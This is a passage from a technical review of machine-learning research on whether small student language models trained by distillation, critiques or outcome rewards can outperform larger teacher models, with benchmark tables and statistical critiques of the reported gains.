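| 49 | 0.988 | 0.830 | 82.0% |
| 750 | 0.904 | 0.830 | 75.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.838 | 0.830 | 69.5% |

At the peak, the student has learned nearly all it can from the teacher on the decision where it was weak, and has lost almost none of its advantage on the decision where it was strong. After that, it can only lose that advantage, and its success rate falls towards 68.9%. The KL divergence between the models shrinks throughout, so it can't be used to detect when the student starts to get worse.

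The example shows that overshoot is possible, but it doesn't fit the experiments closely. Zhong and colleagues chose the learning speeds for illustration, and the model's decline takes far longer than its rise. In the real Qwen student, successful actions that the teacher strongly disfavoured lost two-thirds of their probability within five updates.

In the two-decision model, the student also can't overshoot its teacher unless it starts out better at one of the decisions. Yet the Gemma student developed many of its useful departures from its teacher during training. Among the successful actions that the researchers later protected, the median probability was 0.002 before training and 0.88 when protection began. These strengths may have emerged because correcting one decision also changed others through shared parameters. The two-decision model leaves out this effect because it treats the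 decisions as independent.

### Whether the peak is an accident of testing

Zhong and colleagues found each peak by comparing saved versions of the student on the same tasks they used for the reported scores. This inflates the result, because the highest score is more likely than the others to be a lucky one.

The researchers also tried a stopping rule that used only the student's success during training. On ALFWorld, it selected versions that scored the same as the peaks, 82.8% for Gemma and 86.1% for Qwen, so the students' leads there aren't explained by choosing versions on the test tasks. The final Gemma student, which involved no such choice, also led its teacher by 4.8 points, although the final Qwen student led by only 0.7.

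The choice of version matters more on ScienceWorld. The stopping rule selected a version of the Qwen student that scored 40.6%, below the teacher's 42.4%. The best version scored 44.4%, but the evidence that this student outperformed its teacher depends on choosing that version after seeing the test results.

### Protecting the student's successful choices

Zhong and colleagues designed Success-Preserving On-Policy Distillation (SPOD) to keep the repairs and prevent the erosion. When the student completes a task, SPOD removes the teacher's correction for any action to which the student gave a higher probability than the teacher did. If that action's probability is below 0.5, SPOD also raises it. Everywhere else, the student trains with ordinary OPD.

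Removing the teacher's correction and pushing successful actions towards a probability of 0.5 are both useful. Suppose the teacher gives a successful action a probability of 0.16. In a simplified calculation with only one decision, the push alone would leave the probability at 0.40, because the correction would still pull it towards 0.16. On ALFWorld, removing the corrections raised the final score from 80.7% to 87.8% for Qwen and from 73.7% to 87.0% for Gemma. Adding the push raised the scores to 91.0% and 88.9%.

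With SPOD, both students outscored their teachers on all three sets of tasks, though the Gemma student led by only 0.6 points on ScienceWorld. But unlike ordinary OPD, SPOD requires information about whether each attempt succeeded. To test how much a student could improve from this information alone, the researchers trained the Qwen student with GRPO, using outcome rewards and no teacher.

| Qwen3.5-2B | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
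|---|---|---|---|
| 27B teacher | 80.0 | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| GRPO, no teacher | 85.2 | 42.8 | 52.8 |
| SPOD | 91.0 | 50.3 | 55.9 |

The 2B model outperformed the 27B model on all three tasks even when trained without it. Training with the teacher still worked better, as SPOD scored 5.5 points higher than GRPO on average and used about a quarter of the GPU time. But the 27B model had no training on these tasks, so the results don't show how well it would do with the same training.

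### Going further in the teacher's direction

Reinforcement learning changes a model's probabilities. If those changes improved the teacher, making them slightly larger in the student might improve the student further. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, do this with a method called ExOPD. It compares the teacher with a reference model, usually the student before distillation, and aims for

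log P_S = log P_T + (λ − 1) · (log P_T − log P_ref) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to one. When λ is 1, this is ordinary OPD and the student's target is the teacher. When λ is greater than 1, the target lies beyond the teacher, in the direction from the reference model to the teacher.

Suppose only two tokens could come next. The reference model gives the better one a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives it 0.8. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1.25, which makes the student's target 0.85. If the teacher had become worse than the reference model here, the student's target would be worse still. The method exaggerates every difference between the two models, as DPO did with bold headings. When Yang and colleagues raised λ to 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall.

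In the main experiment, the reference model was Qwen3-4B with thinking mode off, and the teacher was the same model after reinforcement learning in mathematics. The student started from the reference model. The researchers also trained the teacher for longer, to check whether the student had only gained what the teacher would have learned next. The scores are averages over four mathematics competitions.

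| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 46.0 |
| Teacher after 100 more steps of reinforcement learning | 46.9 |
| Student, ordinary OPD | 46.5 |
| Student, ExOPD | 48.0 |
| Teacher trained for 1,200 steps in total | 51.9 |
| Student of the 1,200-step teacher, ExOPD | 52.2 |

Fifty steps of ExOPD improved the student more than 100 further steps of reinforcement learning improved the teacher. With the best-trained teacher, the student's lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, although its lead in programming was 1.2. One explanation is that much of the advantage in mathematics came from improvements that the teacher would also have made with more training.

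These teachers and students were the same size. When Yang and colleagues used a much larger teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, students trained with ExOPD did better than those trained with ordinary OPD but still scored far below the teacher's 59.7. A 4B student scored 45.3 with ExOPD and 42.6 with ordinary OPD, and a 1.7B student scored 25.4 and 23.1.

One difficulty is that a large teacher and a small reference model differ in more than what the teacher learned from reinforcement learning. Using the version of the teacher from before that training as the reference removes the other differences. This helped when the teacher had 4B parameters and the student 1.7B, but it takes more compute and requires a version that developers don't always release.

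### Using rewards to decide when to follow the teacher

*Dr. OPD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses outcome rewards to decide how much weight to give each of the teacher's token scores. The method estimates the change to the student's parameters that would follow the teacher at a particular token and the change that would increase the student's success rate. The teacher's correction gets more weight if the two changes point in similar directions and less if they point in opposite directions.

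The measure of agreement, called the token's credit, is the inner product of the two changes. The weight is

w = 1 + 0.4 × credit / typical size of credits

with a minimum of 0.001 and a maximum of 3. A token whose credit is positive and of typical size gets a weight of 1.4, and one with a negative credit twice the typical size gets 0.2. Wang and colleagues prove that, for small enough steps and with exact calculations, one such update raises the expected reward at least as much as an ordinary OPD update would. The proof doesn't address whether the student can pass its teacher.

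The table shows averages over five mathematics tests, with thinking mode off.

| Model and training | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B before training | 22.6 |
| Student, ordinary OPD | 25.3 |
| Student, OPD with GRPO added | 25.6 |
| Student, Dr. OPD | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, the teacher | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-4B after its own reinforcement learning | 55.2 |

The student outscored its teacher by 0.9 points in mathematics but trailed it by 4.3 points in programming. The mathematics lead is fragile because the researchers chose each student's best saved version using the same tests whose scores they report. They also tried five values for the 0.4 in the formula, and the student outscored its teacher with only one of them. With 0.3, it scored 27.8.

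Adding outcome rewards as a separate goal barely improved on ordinary OPD, so using them to weight the teacher's scores seems to matter. But the study has no student trained on outcome rewards alone, so it is hard to tell how much the teacher contributed. The last row of the table comes closest to showing how the teacher would do with the same help. Reinforcement learning raised the 4B model by 21.1 points, putting it far ahead of the 1.7B student.

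The student may also have had much of this ability already. It scored 25.6% on AIME 2024 after training with Wang and colleagues' method, but without that training, the 1.7B model scored 46.6% with thinking mode on in Ding and Zhang's tests.

### Building on the student's earlier training

In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (Fang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an 8B student outperformed its 30B teacher without any outcome rewards. The student averaged 76.11% on six mathematics tests, while the teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, averaged 73.82%. The same student averaged 65.74% with ordinary OPD and 67.04% with ExOPD.

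Fang and colleagues first examined where a teacher and student disagree. The average difference between their log-probabilities was 3.5 times as large on tokens that affect the style of an answer, such as "finally" or formatting marks, as on mathematical tokens. OPD therefore makes large corrections where the teacher differs only in phrasing.

Their method, Student-Delta On-Policy Distillation (SD-OPD), takes the size of each correction from the student's own history instead. It compares the current student with the base model from which the student was made. The advantage of token y is roughly

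- log [P_S(y) / P_base(y)], if log [P_T(y) / P_S(y)] has the same sign
- 0, otherwise

The full method first subtracts from each log ratio its average over the likely tokens at that position.

For example, say the base model gives the word "suppose" a probability of 0.02 and the current student gives it 0.10. If the teacher gives it 0.12, matching the teacher would raise the probability further, so SD-OPD reinforces the increase with an advantage of log(0.10/0.02), or 1.61. In ordinary OPD the advantage would be only log(0.12/0.10), or 0.18. If the teacher gives the word 0.05, ordinary OPD would make it less likely, but SD-OPD leaves it alone. Like SPOD, SD-OPD therefore avoids undoing some of the student's strengths, although it doesn't check whether they lead to correct answers.

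The method still needs the teacher. When Fang and colleagues trained a 1.7B student without checking that its changes agreed with the teacher, the student exaggerated its own habits until it wrote only a few meaningless tokens and scored zero on every test. When they kept the check but measured the student's changes only once, at the start, its average score was 34.47%, compared with 52.64% for the full method and 42.87% for ordinary OPD. The student's earlier training determined how large the corrections were, the teacher determined which ones to allow, and repeated practice gave the student new changes to build on.

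The 8B student takes up less memory than its teacher but does more computation per token, because the teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. The 4B student, which also uses slightly more parameters per token than the teacher, scored 70.55%, and the 1.7B student scored 53.14%. Neither outperformed the teacher.

The margin of 2.29 points is also small for a single training run. The 8B student led on four of the six tests, by up to 9 points on AIME 2025, but trailed by 4.8 points on AIME 2026. Fang and colleagues tested the final version of each student, which makes the result more reliable than if they had picked the best version.

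It is hard to tell how much the student learned, because the researchers kept thinking mode off and didn't report the untrained 8B student's score with it on. In an experiment with the 1.7B student and the same teacher, answers grew from about 1,700 tokens to about 6,000 within 20 rounds of training. The 1.7B student's earlier training had made words such as "suppose", "maybe" and "try" more likely. This suggests that SD-OPD may partly restore the long reasoning the student had learned before, as the entropy-scaled penalties seemed to do.

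The 30B model also received no further training. Fang and colleagues could have compared it with its base model in the same way, using another strong model to check the direction of each change. Without that test, the result shows that an 8B model with additional training can outperform this 30B model as released, but not that it would still do so if both models were trained to their limits.

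## Testing on unseen kinds of task

Most of the students that outscored their teachers did so on the kind of task they were trained on, such as competition mathematics or household tasks in a text-based environment. That may be enough for a student with one narrow use. A student meant to replace the large model in general use must also handle kinds of task it wasn't trained on, and the evidence on those is more limited and less favourable.

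### Four kinds of change

The table shows how a test can differ from the training data when a student model is trained on sums like 7 + 3 × 4.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| New questions of the same kind | 9 + 2 × 6 |
| Harder questions | A ten-step calculation with fractions and cubes |
| New subject | How many electrons does a nitride ion have? |
| New environment | Find the cheapest kettle in an online shop and order two |

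A gain from training can disappear even on new questions of the same kind. In tests by Adhinarta and colleagues, self-distillation improved Qwen3-8B's performance on the programming problems it trained on, but not on new ones.

*Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* (2025) tests models on an easy and a hard set of olympiad problems. R1-Distill-7B averaged 47.5% on the easy set and 11.1% on the hard one. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, the same model after reinforcement learning, averaged 63.0% and 12.2%. The extra training raised the average score by 15.5 points on the easy set but only about one point on the hard one.

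Much of the small model's drop must come from the problems themselves, because the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, a stronger model, also fell, from 91.4% to 31.2%. The small model's scores alone therefore don't show that it learned only easy mathematics. Researchers need to measure both student and teacher on every kind of test. They need the teacher's scores to tell a student that generalises badly from a test that is hard for everyone, and scores on familiar questions to tell whether a gap has widened or was always there.

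It also helps to report both models' scores along with the gap, because a gap in points shrinks when both scores approach zero. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B trailed o3-mini by 28.4 points on the easy set and by only 19.0 on the hard one, but its score fell from 69% of o3-mini's to 39%.

### A 7B student against GPT-4o

After critique fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored GPT-4o, which wrote the critiques, on two of the seven benchmarks Wang, Yue and Chen compared them on. The last column gives the gap recovery rate, calculated from their scores.

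| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | GPT-4o | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 40.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 367% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 9.3 | – |
| MATH | 55.4 | 80.2 | 81.1 | 96% |
| OlympiadBench | 16.1 | 41.6 | 43.3 | 94% |
| GPQA | 31.0 | 39.4 | 51.6 | 41% |
| MMLU-Pro | 39.3 | 47.5 | 74.7 | 23% |
| TheoremQA | 37.4 | 40.4 | 54.7 | 17% |
| Average | 32.7 | 48.1 | 51.7 | 81% |

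AIME has no recovery rate because the student scored slightly higher than GPT-4o before training.

The student roughly matched GPT-4o on the competition-style problems in MATH and OlympiadBench. It was far behind on GPQA's science questions, MMLU-Pro's academic and professional subjects, and TheoremQA, which requires knowing and applying particular theorems. These subjects weren't entirely new to the student, because its training questions came from WebInstruct, which is about 65% mathematics but also covers physics, chemistry, business and the humanities.

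The average makes the student look closer to GPT-4o than it is. AMC23 and AIME have only 70 questions between them, but they make up two-sevenths of the average. Without them, the student averages 49.8 and GPT-4o 61.1.

The two leads are also weak evidence that training on critiques helps. The copy of the student that had only imitated GPT-4o's answers also beat GPT-4o, scoring 62.5 on AMC23 and 13.3 on AIME. In *AceMath* (2024), a 7B mathematics model trained without critiques solved 26 of the 40 AMC23 problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large general-purpose model, solved 21. Evidently, several kinds of training could enable small specialised models to beat general ones on AMC23.

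GPT-4o is also a dated baseline. It answers without long reasoning, and by the end of 2025, *AgentMath* (2025) listed a score of 93.4 on AIME 2024 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The student is also not exactly being compared with its own critic, because the GPT-4o scores come from the August 2024 version and the critiques come from a later one.

### What 30 or 40 questions can show

Minerva Math has 272 problems and MATH-500 has 500, according to *AlphaOne* (2025). With only 30 on AIME 2024 and 40 on AMC23, luck matters a great deal. If a model would solve a share p of all problems of a certain kind, its score on n of them has a standard error of

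√[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error of the student's 20.0% on AIME is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Test | Student | GPT-4o | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 questions) | 20.0 ± 7.3 | 9.3 ± 5.3 | 10.7 ± 9.0 |
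| AMC23 (40 questions) | 67.5 ± 7.4 | 47.5 ± 7.9 | 20.0 ± 10.8 |

By convention, researchers call a lead statistically significant when it is at least about two standard errors. The student's lead over GPT-4o is 1.2 standard errors on AIME and 1.8 on AMC23, so neither test establishes that the student is better, though the AMC23 result comes close.

The AIME calculation is approximate. GPT-4o's score of 9.3% is 2.8 of the 30 questions, so it must be an average over several attempts, which makes its error a little smaller. The score also depends on who measures it. *System 2 thinking in OpenAI's o1-preview model* (2024) quotes OpenAI's own figure of 12% for GPT-4o on the 2024 exams, which would reduce the student's lead to 8 points.

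Errors of this size are normal for AIME. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports standard errors of 6 to 9 points for leading models on AIME 2024. Across the 2024 and 2025 exams, it reports only one case in which another model beat the 16B model under study by a statistically significant margin.

MATH is a much larger test, but the student's score of 80.2 is probably slightly too high, because Wang, Yue and Chen chose which saved version of the model to use based on its results on MATH-500. GPT-4o's score of 81.1 involved no such selection, so we can conclude at most that the two models are roughly level.

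### Questions the model has seen before

Public test questions are on the web, often with their solutions, and can end up in a model's pre-training data, which researchers call contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for contamination by giving models the first 60% of each question and letting them continue. The table shows how often the model reproduced the rest of the question exactly.

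| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

The last two tests are newer than the Qwen model. In one example from MATH-500, the closely related Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

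A model's score on a mathematics test can rise without the model learning any mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a 50% chance of reward whether or not it was correct. The model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. On AIME 2025, none of the substitutes for rewarding correct answers changed the score by more than 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from these substitutes or got worse.

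Rewards assigned by coin toss can have an effect because GRPO limits how far each update can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, further rewards have no effect once the probability has risen 20% above its old value, and further penalties have no effect once it has fallen 20% below. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and random pushes up and down roughly cancel out. A token at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit of 1.02, so the limits block some of its penalties but none of its rewards. Its probability therefore drifts upwards, which is how random rewards strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write.

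The two teams explain the gain differently. Shao and colleagues point to a habit of reasoning in Python code without running it. The share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90% with training, and before training those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. More frequent use of code can't explain the whole gain, however. If every answer had used code and the success rate of such answers had stayed the same, the score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%, about half the actual gain.

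Wu and colleagues think the model was retrieving memorised answers. They generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps and repeated the training. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, random rewards did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. This fits their explanation, but long calculations differ from MATH problems in other ways besides being new. A habit that helps with algebra or geometry might do little for a ten-step calculation.

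*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, suggests the strength of the starting model as another possible cause and treats the question as open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random-reward training on strings of random tokens had sharply different effects depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B. An instruction alone can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which random rewards then sometimes reinforce. Memory of test questions may therefore be only part of the explanation.

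A third source of false gains is the prompt format. Wu and colleagues found that the untrained base models scored much lower on MATH-500 with Qwen's official chat template than without it. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it could reach without the template.

For critique fine-tuning, possible memorisation matters most in the comparison with GPT-4o. The student matched or passed GPT-4o on four tests, and its base model could partly recite the questions from three of them. GPT-4o may have seen those questions too, but OpenAI has not published its training data. The comparison between critiques and demonstrations is more reliable because both copies of the student started from the same base model. Their scores differed most on Minerva Math, whose questions the base model could hardly recite. One kind of training could still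 be better at bringing out memorised answers, so the result needs support from new questions and other model families. Wu and colleagues saw similar signs of memorisation in Qwen3, the source of many student models in research on on-policy distillation.

### Small specialists on new tasks

Research on human behaviour separates familiar tasks from new ones more cleanly. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters to predict people's choices in 160 psychological experiments. They used ordinary fine-tuning on the choices, with no teacher or critiques. The study therefore shows how small fine-tuned models generalise, but it doesn't test whether critiques help.

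The tests covered new participants in familiar experiments and 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The score was the loss on each choice, so lower is better. The ranges and size effects in the table come from the eight Qwen3 and Llama models, which are the easiest to compare.

| | Familiar experiments | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best model without fine-tuning (Qwen3-14B) | 0.647 | 0.869 |
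| Range of fine-tuned models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Fine-tuned models that beat the best untuned one | 14 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Advantage of a tenfold larger Qwen3, untuned | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| Advantage of a tenfold larger Qwen3, fine-tuned | 0.014 | 0.104 |

In familiar experiments, the eight fine-tuned models assigned geometric average probabilities of 58% to 60% to the choices people made. In new experiments, the range was 36% to 45%. Fine-tuning removed about three-quarters of the larger Qwen model's advantage on familiar experiments but only about an eighth of it on new ones. A 0.6B model matched a 70B model on familiar experiments when the fine-tuning had enough adjustable parameters.

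Fine-tuning may have helped more often than the count of three out of fourteen suggests, because the comparison was with an untuned 14B model. A much smaller model can improve on its own starting point and still fail to beat that model. Oh and Gobet varied the number of participants in the training data but not the number of experiments, and they suspect that a wider variety of experiments would help more than additional participants.

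Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, found a sharper reversal with Italian medical text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, again without critiques, on tasks such as finding drug names, filling in case reports and answering exam questions. They compared it with Qwen3-32B, which had no further training but was given four worked examples in its prompt.

| Test data | 1.7B before training | 1.7B after | 32B with four examples |
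|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets used in training | 36.8 | 63.9 | 54.7 |
| Six unseen datasets | 33.2 | 39.3 | 61.7 |

The small model went from a lead of 9.2 points to a deficit of 22.4 points on the unseen datasets. Its own score on those datasets still rose by 6.1 points after training, so a comparison with only its earlier score would have suggested that the training generalised.

Part of the reversal comes from the choice of tasks. The unseen datasets covered only two of the five kinds of task, finding medical terms and answering exam questions, in equal numbers. On those two kinds in the familiar datasets, the small model averaged 63.3 and the large one 66.3. On comparable tasks, then, the small model's deficit grew from 3 points to 22, which is still a large change. Its biggest lead had come from linking medical tests to their results, where it scored 37.9 and the 32B model 11.5. Scoring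 on that task requires exact matches with the annotators' labels, and fine-tuning trains a model to follow the annotators' conventions.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few transfer tests that involve critiques. Its critic learned by reinforcement learning, without a stronger model to imitate. Training first rewarded the critic for judging correctly whether an answer was right, and then also for critiques that led another model, the actor, to a correct revision. After training, the actor answers, the critic comments and the actor revises.

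With Qwen2.5-7B in both roles, the critic raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on the three collections it had trained on. On two others, it raised accuracy from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of school word problems, and from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA. Xi and colleagues call these tests out-of-domain, but the training data also included school word problems from GSM8K, so SVAMP is close to a set of new questions of the same kind. TheoremQA differs more from the training data, and the gain there was small. A critic trained only to imitate critiques raised the score to 20.5%. The critique and revision also need extra computation, so these scores don't measure a small model working alone. On MATH, though, using that computation for critique and revision helped more than using it to generate three times as many answers and take a majority vote.

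### The false promise of imitation

The contrast between narrow and general gains is older than critique training. In 2023, several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues then trained models of up to 13 billion parameters in the same way for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

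Automatic tests gave a different picture. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, which asks for facts about Wikipedia topics.

| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of request | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to about 6,000 similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on a broad collection of its answers made both students worse, while targeted training closed 64% of the 13B model's gap with ChatGPT. The broadly trained students had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the share of their answers that were also lists rose from 13% to 81%, and nearly all their answers took an authoritative tone. The raters often missed the factual errors in these answers.

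Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation. Base models have since improved greatly, and a 7B model now often has considerable mathematical skill from pre-training. Student models can also copy long worked reasoning instead of short chat answers. Gudibande and colleagues also left open whether feedback from the larger model would work better than its answers, which is the idea behind critique training and on-policy distillation. Their pessimism about imitation no longer holds for mathematics or for other tasks with plenty of suitable training data.

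Their distinction between targeted and general imitation has held up better. It also fits the Qwen model trained on a teacher's critiques instead of its answers, which closed 96% of its gap to GPT-4o on MATH but only 23% on MMLU-Pro.

### Designing a fairer test

To test whether critiques of mathematics answers can make an 8B student a substitute for the 32B teacher that writes them, researchers could train one copy of the student on critiques, another on the teacher's demonstrations and a third on outcome rewards. All three should use the same problems and the same total computation. The experiment should include students from at least two model families, because a result on Qwen may not hold for others. Researchers should also test the untrained student with a well-chosen prompt. In a post on reinforcement-learning claims, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least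 beat its own base model when the base model is given a few worked examples.

The test questions need to be written after the release of every model involved. One set could contain competition problems like those in training, another could contain much harder ones, a third could cover chemistry and law, and a fourth could consist of tasks in an online shop. The training data should contain no chemistry, law or shopping. The researchers would use separate practice questions to choose prompts and saved versions of the models, and would open the four test sets only once.

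The teacher's prompts should be written as carefully as the student's, and both models should use the same mode of reasoning and get the same number of tries. Equal length limits and equal computation are both worth testing. The teacher has four times as many parameters, so it does about four times as much computation when the length limits are equal, and the student can write about four times as many tokens when computation is equal. Any help the student gets from a critic during the test counts towards its budget. Another copy of the teacher should train on critiques of its own answers, to show whether the student has caught up or has only had practice the teacher lacked.

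Each kind of training needs several runs with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026) averages five training runs for each method it compares, and 32 attempts at each AIME and AMC problem. This averaging reduces the effect of chance on a model's training and answers, but not on which 30 problems are on the test, so the number of questions still matters.

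Both models answer the same questions, so researchers should compare them question by question. On AMC23, the critique-trained student solved 27 problems and GPT-4o solved 19, but these totals alone don't determine how often chance would produce a difference that large. If the student solved the same 19 problems as GPT-4o and eight more, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time. If the student instead solved 16 that GPT-4o missed, and missed eight that GPT-4o solved, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time.

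If the models disagree on a share d of n questions and their scores differ by δ, the standard error of the difference is

√[(d − δ²) / n]

If two models disagree on 30% of 500 questions and their scores differ by 5 points, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, so the test could just about detect a difference that size. With 40 questions, the standard error would be 8.6 points.

The most informative result would be how much each lead changes between sets of questions. Suppose the student trained on critiques beats the copy trained on demonstrations by 6 points on competition problems. If it also leads by about 6 points in chemistry and in the online shop, the critiques have probably taught it a general habit of checking its reasoning. If the lead disappears on those tasks, the critiques have taught it something specific to mathematics.

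## What still depends on scale

The claim that scale is unnecessary can mean at least four things:

- A small model is enough in use. After training, it does the work as well as a large one.
- A small critic is enough in training, so useful feedback doesn't have to come from a large model.
- Distillation lowers total computation, even when the bill includes the teacher.
- Nobody needs to build large models at all.

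A small model can be enough to do a task even if training it depended on a large one. Suppose a company trains a 4B model to handle refunds, using critiques from a 400B model, and the 4B model ends up handling them just as well as the larger model. The company can then use the 4B model alone for refunds, but the critiques used to train it came from the 400B model, which somebody had to pay to train.

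### Small models in use

On a narrow task, a very small model can outperform a larger teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, a 2026 paper, describes training Qwen3-0.6B on logic puzzles about characters who either always lie or always tell the truth. The student's 8B teacher had been trained on the puzzles with GRPO and solved 64.5% of them. The student passed that score with a variant of on-policy distillation (OPD), but with ordinary OPD its performance collapsed partway through training and never caught up with the teacher's. The teacher's training had stopped after 105 steps, so the teacher may have had room to improve.

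Size matters more when the requests are varied. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a system in which one 70B model drafts several answers, a second comments on them, a third edits them, and a reward model picks the best. They then trained an 8B and a 70B Llama model to copy the system's final answers. Arena Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model. Arena Hard has harder requests, and AlpacaEval corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

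| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard | 18.3 | 55.5 | 62.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 41.5 | 35.0 | 61.6 |

Both students learned a lot from the same text. The 70B model's lead over the 8B model shrank from 44 points to 33 on Arena Hard but grew from 14 to 20 on AlpacaEval. The Arena Hard figure probably overstates the 8B model's improvement, because its answers became more than twice as long. The whole system scored about 91 on Arena Hard, so the 8B student closed half of its gap to the system and the 70B student closed about nine-tenths. Larger models tend to keep an even bigger lead on kinds of tasks that a small model hasn't trained on.

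### Whether the critic has to be large

*HelpSteer3* also directly tests the effect of critic size. More than 7,000 people wrote feedback on models' answers, and others edited the answers to match. Wang and colleagues trained critics and editors of two sizes on this data, then used them to improve other models' answers without training those models further. The table shows Arena Hard scores.

| Model that wrote the first answer | No help | 8B critic and editor | 70B critic and editor |
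|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.3 | 15.8 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 83.9 | 86.4 |

The small pair made both models slightly worse. The large pair nearly doubled the 8B model's score, but the 70B model's gain of 1.4 points is within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval's easier requests, the small pair did raise the 70B model's score, from 57.6 to 63.2, compared with 64.4 for the large pair.

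The experiment changed the critic and the editor together, so we can't tell which of them needed to be large. The editor writes the final text, and the 70B editor writes much better than the 8B model it was correcting. But asking the 70B model directly would have worked far better than having it edit the small model's draft. The edited answers scored only 34.0, while the model the editor was made from scores 62.4 when it answers on its own.

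*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) reports the opposite result with a critic of only 4B parameters that advises an agent partway through a task. In training, the agent stops at a random step, the critic writes 16 alternative pieces of advice, and the agent continues from each one. Advice that leads to success earns a reward. Training updates only the critic and uses no critiques from any other source.

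The main test was MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from two to four passages. For comparison, the researchers prompted an untrained copy of the 4B model to give advice, and did the same with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The table shows the percentage of questions each agent answered correctly.

| Agent | No adviser | 4B, prompted | Kimi K3, prompted | 4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
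| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The trained critic was the best adviser for every agent, although it was trained with only the 4B one. With the 30B agent, its lead over Kimi K3 is 41.6 to 36.0, which is only 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. With the other three agents, the lead is between 14 and 21 points, which chance can't easily explain. Kimi K3 also did worse with its own advice than with no advice.

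These scores are weak evidence of Kimi K3's general ability. All the models had to work within 8,192 tokens, which may have limited a model of that kind, and a 27B agent beat it. The scores also compare a trained specialist with a generalist following a prompt. Among the untrained advisers, having 700 times as many parameters improved the results of two agents and worsened those of two others.

The advantage was less consistent when the agents weren't working from MuSiQue's supplied passages. When they had to search Wikipedia, the critic trained for that setting raised the three larger agents' scores by between 0.8 and 6.2 points. Neither trained critic had practised customer service for an online shop. On that task, they raised the 27B agent's score from 50.3% to 58.1% and 59.1%, but Kimi K3's advice raised it to 59.7%. On a web-search test, one of the trained critics lowered the same agent's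 score by 4.3 points.

Training can matter more than size in a critic, but size still matters. The large *HelpSteer3* critics did better than the small ones with the same training, and GPT-4o's critiques taught a student more than GPT-4o-mini's. Polezhaev and colleagues didn't train a large critic by their own method, so we don't know how much better it would do than a small one.

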